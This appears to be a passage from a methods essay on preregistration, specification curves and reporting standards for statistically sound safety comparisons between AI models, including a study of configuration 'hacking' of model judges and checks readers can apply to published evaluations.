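They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, models classified 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Public chatbots did not exist then, so the true share of AI reviews is taken to be zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

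Twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did both tasks under 11 configurations. These included a plain prompt, a prompt with worked examples, a prompt that hinted at the desired answer, a high temperature, and batches of ten items. A configuration "hacked" a model if at least 3% of reviews were classified as AI-written, or if the second day came out lower in at least 53% of pairs. The researchers then checked whether the same configuration also hacked the next model released.

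| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked by moving to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for the share blocked | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Hacks on the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, blocked in the registered test | 1 | 5 |

They also followed their own advice, registering the data, configurations, thresholds and eligibility rule on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had hacked GPT-5.4, the last model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of hacks blocked runs from about 49% to 97%. GPT-5.4 was not on the registered list of earlier models, but the result is similar when starting from GPT-5.3, where all five hacks failed.

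These percentages need careful interpretation because a result counts as a hack if the rate is above a fixed threshold, even if it isn't statistically significant. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads 31% of the time, so many of the hacks in the diary task could be due to chance. Thomas and colleagues note that a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would require 59%. Only two of the 44 diary hacks reached that level, and none of the six in the registered test did.

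In the published results for each model and configuration on the diary task, configurations that had hacked one model also hacked the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), while those that had not hacked the first model hacked the next in 31 of 129 cases (24%). Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next, which supports the protocol. But rerunning the same model on new diaries would also remove chance excesses, and the study doesn't report how many hacks such a rerun would have blocked.

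The peer reviews are better evidence. In that data, 26% of hacks were followed by another, compared with 10% when the previous model had not been hacked, so some of the manipulation carried over. Some of the hacks were also too large to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it got them in batches, and the next model to give valid answers labelled none as AI-written.

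Someone trying to beat the protocol would register a configuration with a good record across models. In the diary task, two configurations account for 10 of the 12 hacks that carried over. Thomas and colleagues tested two such strategies, picking either the configuration with the highest rate on the latest model or the one with the most hacks so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. Within a single provider's models it blocked at least half, though some of those groups were very small.

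To check whether the safeguard also hid real effects, the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. Tests on the next model detected the effect again about as often as tests on the same model with resampled data. The wait for the next eligible release was also short, with a median of 10.3 days for someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

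Waiting for a new model without registering the analysis would not have been enough. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher who was free to search would have found one that worked.

### What carries over to a safety comparison

Thomas and colleagues used language models to label texts, which is what a model judge does, though they did not compare models for safety. An evaluator could therefore register the judge's prompt, the threshold and the rule for which models are eligible, then have the next eligible release score the answers. This would also solve the earlier problem that a better judge may come out between the plan and the test.

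She can't wait for new models in the same way, because testing a future model C wouldn't show whether A is less safe than B. She may already have A's and B's answers to public items on her computer, and those answers are partly due to chance. If she registers the weapons category because A happened to do badly on it, the new judge will score the same bad answers and she will get the same result. Waiting for a new judge protects against a prompt tuned to one judge's errors, but not against chance differences between the models on a particular set of items.

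Errors that most judges share, such as preferring answers that begin with an apology, will probably remain too, so the evaluator still needs people to label a random sample of answers. They can do this before the new judge exists, so that she can't adjust either the labels or the judge to fit the other.

Evaluators often want to know whether a developer's next release is safer than its current one, and this is one kind of comparison that outsiders can register before one of the models is released. They must not select the items by looking at the current model's failures. A later model tested only on the ten scenarios that Astra failed most often could look safer even if it were not, because the scenarios were chosen for Astra's failures. Registering before the release helps the developer's own team less, since it can test checkpoints long before the public sees the model.

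### Items that nobody has run

For two released models, new items are the better safeguard, because neither model has answered them. The simplest version is to divide a benchmark at random, develop the prompts and scoring rule on one part, and run the registered comparison on the other. If items come from templates, all items from the same template have to go in the same part. Splitting the benchmark makes the comparison less precise because it uses fewer items. With half of the 400 items held out, the smallest gap the evaluator could reliably detect would rise from 3.4 points to about 4.8.

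If the benchmark is public, nobody can verify that items were held out, since anyone can run them at any time, and the models may have seen them in training. It is safer to register a plan for writing new items (the topics, the writers, the number per topic) and write them after the registration date. This takes more work, but it also tests whether the result extends beyond one set of prompts.

With a sealed test set, an outside body keeps the items secret and runs the registered analysis itself. It can publish the test file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. When it later releases the items, readers can use the hash to check that nobody changed them.

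Sealing has its own weaknesses. Unless the outside body runs the model on its own computers, the developer's servers receive every item during the first test, so the set may no longer be secret by the second. Scoring successive releases on the same set also lets developers learn what raises the scores. And readers can't look for faulty items or scoring bugs while the set is secret. Publishing the items after one use and writing new ones solves most of these problems, but it is expensive, and detailed prompts about weapons may be too dangerous to publish.

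### Whether registration works in other sciences

There is no direct evidence yet that registration reduces false claims about AI models. The evidence from economics and psychology is mixed, and suggests that a detailed plan matters more than registering itself.

P-hacking tends to leave a surplus of results just past the threshold for significance. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) collected thousands of test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals. They found no meaningful difference in p-hacking between registered and unregistered trials, but significantly less in trials with a complete analysis plan. A registry entry can consist of little more than a title, a hypothesis and a date, which rules out very few ways of analysing the data.

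Some psychology journals offer registered reports, in which the journal reviews a study's plan before the data exist and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared these reports with ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in nearly all the ordinary papers, but in fewer than half of the registered reports.

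P-hacking explains only part of this huge difference. Journals can't reject a registered report for an uninteresting result, and many of the reports repeated earlier studies that may have been wrong. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary papers with registered studies that mostly lacked this protection. They did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the registered studies, though these tended to have larger samples. Vaccaro cites this study among the evidence that registration reduces positive results and effect sizes, but it does not support that claim.

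None of these researchers assigned registration at random, and careful scientists are probably more likely to write complete plans. I still take two lessons from their studies. The plan has to be as specific as the one in the table, and someone has to commit to publishing the result before it is known. Otherwise a developer can register ten comparisons privately and publish only the one that succeeds. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to two partial defences. The AsPredicted registry blocks near-duplicate entries, and the Open Science Framework makes entries public after a delay.

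A public registry for this field would also let readers count unpublished comparisons. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, proposes one, partly to keep a record of failed experiments. It warns that a failed experiment is weak evidence if the work was poor, so someone would have to check quality, and the people best able to do that may have more valuable things to do.

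### Objections

A fixed plan restricts only what evaluators may present as a test of a hypothesis they held in advance. They can still look for surprises, which may matter most in safety work, despite the common worry that a plan makes evaluators miss them. Vaccaro argues that the restriction helps unexpected findings, because a finding is much more credible if researchers label it as exploratory and then confirm it in a registered study. AISI's team defined the stages of an attack by reading transcripts, and could hardly have written those definitions beforehand, but they could register them now for a test on new scenarios.

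Registration is less useful when a study's only aim is to find new failures. The University of Marburg's *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* (2026) presents a similar argument about statistical simulations, that registration mainly lets readers see which conditions the researchers considered and why, and that how much this helps depends on the study's aims.

The objection that researchers depart from their plans without saying so is harder to answer. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked early registered studies in a leading psychology journal against their plans. Nearly all departed from the plan, and very few disclosed every departure. The check was possible only because the plans were registered. Readers can criticize Gringras's departures for the same reason, whereas most benchmark papers have no plan to check. A final report that lists each entry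 in the plan beside what the team did would make omissions much easier to spot, and it takes little time to write.

Lack of time is the practical obstacle at AI companies, where a team may have only days between the final version of a model and its release. Carro and colleagues accept that their full protocol doesn't suit very short timelines. But a developer that compares every new model with the last one can register one standing plan and add only the model versions and dates each time, which takes minutes. This may even save time, since teams no longer argue about exclusions in release week. Carro and colleagues mention that AISI uses pre-registration partly to speed up its work. Waiting for a new judge is less practical in release week, when even ten days may be too long.

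Vaccaro disagrees with researchers who think publishing code is enough because anyone can rerun an AI experiment cheaply. Vaccaro argues that published code reproduces the final analysis but does not show the prompts and scoring rules tried first. Few reviewers have time to look for those.

Preregistered studies can also conflict with each other even when every team follows its plan. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a philosophy paper, argues that when many teams study the same problem, each has a reason to register a design that differs from published ones, so careful registered studies can end up disagreeing. This could easily happen with AI models. On Gringras's sycophancy items, a team that registered multiple-choice questions and a team that registered open-ended ones would have ranked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opposite orders. Vaccaro suggests registering several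 formats or prompts together, with a rule for combining the results, so that a disagreement between formats becomes part of the finding.

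## Reporting the paths not taken and checking someone else's comparison

An evaluator who registers several formats together reports more than one analytic path. A specification curve goes further by showing the result under every path a reasonable evaluator might have chosen. Pre-registration can't replace a specification curve, as Steegen et al. (2016) point out. A plan stops the evaluator from picking a path because of its result, but the planned path may still be arbitrary. If she registers only one of two equally good judges, readers don't learn what result the other would have given.

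### Building the curve

Steegen and her colleagues call their version a multiverse analysis. They tried it on a published claim that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had made five arbitrary choices when preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile. Steegen and her colleagues took alternatives from the same researchers' other papers where they could, and combined the options in every possible way, which gave 180 combinations. They dropped 60 whose choices contradicted each other and ran the same test on the other 120. The published p-value was 0.012, but only seven of the 120 combinations gave a significant result.

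*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a three-step method. The analyst first lists the analysis paths that are justified by theory, statistically valid and not redundant with each other. She then runs them all and plots the estimates in order of size, marking below each one the choices that produced it. Finally, she tests whether the estimates as a set differ from what chance alone would produce.

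In an extended version of the invented 400-item comparison, two of model A's answers are unreadable, and model B answered both of those items safely. The evaluator can score the answers with either of two model judges or with a keyword rule. She can count the two unreadable answers as unsafe or drop those items, so there are six paths. The table lists them by the size of the gap, with Bonett-Price intervals and exact McNemar p-values.

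| Scoring rule | Unreadable answers | Unsafe for A only | Unsafe for B only | Gap, in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge | Dropped | 13 | 8 | 1.3 | −1.1 to 3.6 | 0.38 |
| Second judge | Unsafe | 15 | 8 | 1.8 | −0.7 to 4.2 | 0.21 |
| First judge | Dropped | 16 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.1 to 4.9 | 0.052 |
| First judge | Unsafe | 18 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 to 5.5 | 0.023 |
| Keyword rule | Dropped | 20 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 to 6.3 | 0.004 |
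| Keyword rule | Unsafe | 22 | 5 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 6.8 | 0.0015 |

Changing the scoring rule has the largest effect, moving the gap by up to 2.5 points, while dropping the unreadable answers moves it by about half a point. Dropping them under the first judge pushes the p-value above 0.05, but the evidence hardly changes. In that analysis, the interval still excludes zero, and the mid-p version of the test gives a p-value of 0.035.

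An honest summary would be: "B had the lower unsafe rate on all six paths, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. The size of the gap depends mainly on the scoring rule, and under the second judge the data are compatible with no difference." If the evaluator registered one of the paths, she should say which and give its result first. Reporting only that "B is significantly safer (p = 0.0015)" would be correct for one path but would omit the results of the other five.

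The curve also shows what to fix before the next comparison. Steegen et al. call making such fixes "deflating the multiverse". Much of the variation in their example came from a survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", that could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. Clearer wording would have cut the 120 paths to 40. Here, the evaluator could rerun the two unreadable answers with a higher length limit and have people read the items on which the judges disagree. If that shows one judge to be wrong, she can drop that judge, which removes two paths.

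### Why the share of significant paths is not a probability

The share of significant paths depends on which paths the evaluator lists, so three of six p-values below 0.05 do not mean a 50% chance that B is safer. She chose these paths rather than drawing them at random from a population of paths, and she could have listed others. If she adds two more keyword lists that score much like the first, seven of ten paths (70%) are significant. If she instead adds two judges that score like the second one, three of ten (30%) are, even though the models' answers are the same in both cases.

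The paths also share nearly all their data, so they can't count as six separate confirmations. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call this mistake the "illusion of probability", a term from a survey of such displays by Hall and colleagues. Hall's group recommends treating a result from any justified path as possible, however few paths produce it. This is logically safer, but Rohrer and colleagues admit that it doesn't appeal to most readers, because one odd path can then leave every conclusion unsettled.

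### Testing the whole set

A proper test of the whole set of analysis paths estimates how often models that don't differ would produce a curve like the observed one. Because the paths overlap, no simple formula gives this frequency, but the analyst can find it by shuffling the model labels.

Simonsohn and his co-authors explained the method in a working paper, *Specification Curve* (2015), using a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable paths. Female names went with more deaths on 1,704 of them, and 37 of those results were significant. They shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 paths each time. At least 37 paths were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, so the joint p-value is 0.85. The near-unanimous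 direction was also weak evidence (p = 0.16), because paths that share data tend to agree.

For two models that answered the same items, the analyst can toss a coin for each item and, on heads, swap the two models' scores under every scoring rule at once. If the items come from templates, she has to swap whole templates. The result depends on how far the three scoring rules flag the same items, which the table doesn't show. If they overlap as much as its counts allow, exact calculation gives these figures:

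| Summary of the six paths | Observed | How often chance does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess of unsafe answers from A | 11 | 1.7% |
| Significant paths, all in the same direction | 3 | 2.3% |
| Paths in the same direction | 6 | 63% |

Six gaps in the same direction are therefore almost no evidence, but the average gap is fairly good evidence. The summaries can also disagree on real data. In the hurricane paper's second example, on whether job applicants with distinctively Black names gain less from a better CV, the three joint p-values were 0.03, 0.13 and 0.16. An evaluator who sees all three before choosing one has another chance to pick a favorable result, so she should name the summary in advance. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole curve, which would also fix the list of paths.

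A reader who has only the six p-values can't do the shuffling, which needs item-level scores. Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p-values, which gives 0.11 here. An average of p-values can be too low by a factor of up to two, so a cautious reader would double it to 0.22. This test is much weaker than shuffling.

Shuffling protects against an unsuitable formula. In a simulation in the supplement to the 2020 article, Simonsohn and colleagues ran five regressions on data that violated the regressions' assumptions. Each regression gave false positives more than 40% of the time, while the joint tests did so at or just above 5% of the time. The improvement came from the resampling rather than the curve, since resampling each regression separately also brought its error rate down to 5%.

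The shuffling test doesn't protect against a biased judge. It assumes that swapping the models' names would make no difference to the scores, and a judge that scores model A lower for its style breaks that assumption even if both models are equally safe. A small joint p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference in scores, but the difference could come from the models or from the scoring.

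### The objection that bad paths spoil the curve

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that badly chosen paths can make a curve misleading. Suppose an analysis has five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. An analyst who treats all the options as equally reasonable runs 32 paths, and only one of them takes the better option at every choice. That path makes up about 3% of the curve, so a median over all the paths can hide a real effect.

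Del Giudice and Gangestad's example from published work is a study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The researchers measured well-being with any combination of questionnaire items, including single ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from one 25-item scale has a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the full scale. More than 15,000 paths used such shortened measures, which tend to shrink the estimated effect because they are noisy.

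Bad paths can also make a false finding look stronger. In the invented example, the keyword rule is the most doubtful of the three scoring rules, because Gringras's keyword classifier misled him so badly. Without its two paths, A's average excess falls from 11 unsafe answers to 8.5, and chance would produce an excess at least that large 7.8% of the time instead of 1.7%. Including the keyword rule therefore makes a doubtful joint result significant.

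Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting the choices before running anything. Options belong in the same curve only if there is good reason to expect them to be equivalent. They are not equivalent if one measures the thing better, one estimates it more precisely, or they measure different things. On a safety benchmark, a keyword rule and a tested judge differ in quality, while using all 400 items or a random 100 affects only precision. An average over five runs and a count of items with any unsafe run answer different questions, as may multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Each question needs its own curve. If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, Del Giudice and Gangestad advise treating the curve as exploratory.

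Rohrer and colleagues accept the distinctions but doubt that they resolve much. Analysts often won't know whether options are equivalent, and without a registered plan, an analyst can call two options equivalent when that helps her result. The study of teenagers shows how much disputed choices can matter. Its authors concluded from their curves that any link between well-being and technology is small. Twenge and her colleagues disagreed with some of the choices, ran their own curve on the same data sets, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

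Some of the apparent disagreement in such exercises also comes from unclear questions. Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the study in which 29 teams examined red cards in football. When they kept only the analyses that plausibly answered the same question, the results varied much less.

Simonsohn and his co-authors reply that no method can remove judgement from the list of paths, but that it is harder to rig a whole family of analyses unnoticed than a single one. That seems right as long as the evaluator publishes the list with her reasons, because a critic can then remove the paths he rejects and look at the rest. Another answer, described in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025), a tutorial for psychologists, is to have many experts propose the paths.

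Evaluators of AI models can also compare each scoring rule's results with human scores and exclude any rule that does badly on either model's answers, an easy check that researchers who study well-being don't have. Evaluators should set the standard for excluding a rule before they see how each rule affects the gap between the models. This check would probably have removed the keyword rule from the curve above.

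### What to publish

Most of these disputes would be shorter if readers could run the paths themselves. To do that, they need a file with one row per item, listing the item's code, harm category and template, and each model's score on every run under every scoring rule, with unreadable answers marked. For the 400-item example, this is a small spreadsheet. A reader could use it to rerun all six paths, do the shuffling and allow for templates.

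The file can't show what the evaluator left out of it, so the report should also contain:

- the gap between the models with its interval, on the planned path first and then on the others
- the number of model variants, prompts, judges and benchmarks that the team tried, including abandoned ones
- each judge's version, prompt and threshold, and its errors on a human-scored sample, separately for each model
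- every departure from the plan, beside the entry it replaced
- the exact model versions and test dates, because a company can change a model without changing its name

A report should also include results that weaken its case. Krishnamachari tells students to fix one primary metric and a few secondary ones in advance, and to publish the secondary results whether or not they are favorable. He also recommends a short paragraph on where the new method does not help, because readers find that more believable than improvement on every measure. In a safety comparison, that paragraph would name the harm categories in which the new model did worse.

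When models answer each item several times, Ortin asks for the spread between runs as well as the confidence interval, because more runs narrow the interval without making a model's answers more consistent.

### What public bodies ask for

The Canadian government has published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of public bodies that test AI. The network asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. If a model scores the answers, the evaluator should give that model's version and prompt and say to what extent people checked its scores.

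The AAIMES Network describes its advice as consistent with 800-2, the guidance from the American standards agency NIST, but broader, since it isn't limited to automated evaluations. The network also points to a reporting template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and warns that templates have to stay flexible.

The network's list is sound but has two gaps for comparing models. It doesn't cover how many variants or analyses the evaluator tried, so a developer could follow all of it and still publish the best of 27 checkpoints. Its advice on uncertainty also covers only one model at a time. In its example, one model scores 83 out of 100 and another 87, and the overlap between their intervals is given as a reason to doubt that the second is better. That doubt is justified, but overlap is a poor general test when both models answered the same items. On the invented benchmark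 under the first judge, the separate 95% Wilson intervals overlap, running from 4.1% to 8.8% for A and from 1.7% to 5.2% for B, yet the paired test gives p = 0.023. Evaluators should publish an interval for the difference between the models.

Some material has to stay private. The AAIMES Network's examples are test items with dangerous content, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and items that would lose their value if they entered training data. It suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, the developer, and trusted bodies such as government institutes. When evaluators can't publish the items, they should describe how they made and checked them, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

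Evaluators can publish the scores while keeping the test items secret. A row with only a code, a broad category and two verdicts is enough for the paired test and doesn't reveal how to build a weapon. But without the models' answers, outsiders can't try another scoring rule or find a bug like the one that caused the pronoun "I" to be scored as option I. Only a trusted body with access to the full transcripts can do that, and readers have to rely on its report.

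### Checks for a reader who has only the report

Most readers will have only a few percentages and a description of the method, but they can still learn a good deal from these. The checks below start with the quickest.

1. Compare the claim with the items. "Safer" may turn out to mean "refused more of 400 written requests". This catches claims that go beyond the test, but it won't show whether the items were well chosen.

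2. Count the results that could have made the headline. A report with five harm categories and four benchmarks has 20 candidates, enough for one false positive on average if the models don't differ. The developer's previous report is useful here, because a benchmark that has disappeared since then may have gone badly. Privately tested variants leave no trace, and the most a reader can do is ask how many of them the lead would survive.

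3. Look for a dated plan and read it beside the results. A changed main comparison or a new exclusion rule is easy to find this way. The date doesn't prove that the team had not already run the items.

4. Turn the percentages into counts. If no whole number of answers gives the published percentage, some answers are probably missing. Then, if both models had the same number of items, divide the difference between the two unsafe counts by the square root of their sum. For counts of 24 and 12, this gives 12/√36, or 2.0. The formula assumes that the models never failed on the same item, which is the worst case for a paired comparison, so a result well above 2 rules out chance as long as the items are unrelated.

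5. Find out what counts as one observation. If the items or runs come in groups of five, dividing the last result by √5 covers the case in which all five always agree. The 2.0 for counts of 24 and 12 drops to 0.9. If the report doesn't mention templates, a reader can only guess at the grouping from any sample items.

6. Ask how many scoring errors it would take to change the result. Two models and 400 items make 800 answers. A judge that agrees with people on 97.6% of them still disagrees on about 19, and changing one of A's 24 unsafe verdicts to safe is enough to bring the 2.0 down to 1.9. A fragile result isn't necessarily wrong, but a reader can't tell without the judge's error rates for each model.

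7. See which other paths the report shows. If the gap keeps roughly the same size under another judge or prompt, the finding is more credible. One reassuring check may be the best of several, however.

8. Write to the evaluator and ask for the four counts behind the paired test: the items on which both models were unsafe, only A was, only B was, and neither was. A refusal doesn't prove that the result is weak, but the danger of the items can't be the reason, because the counts reveal nothing about their content.
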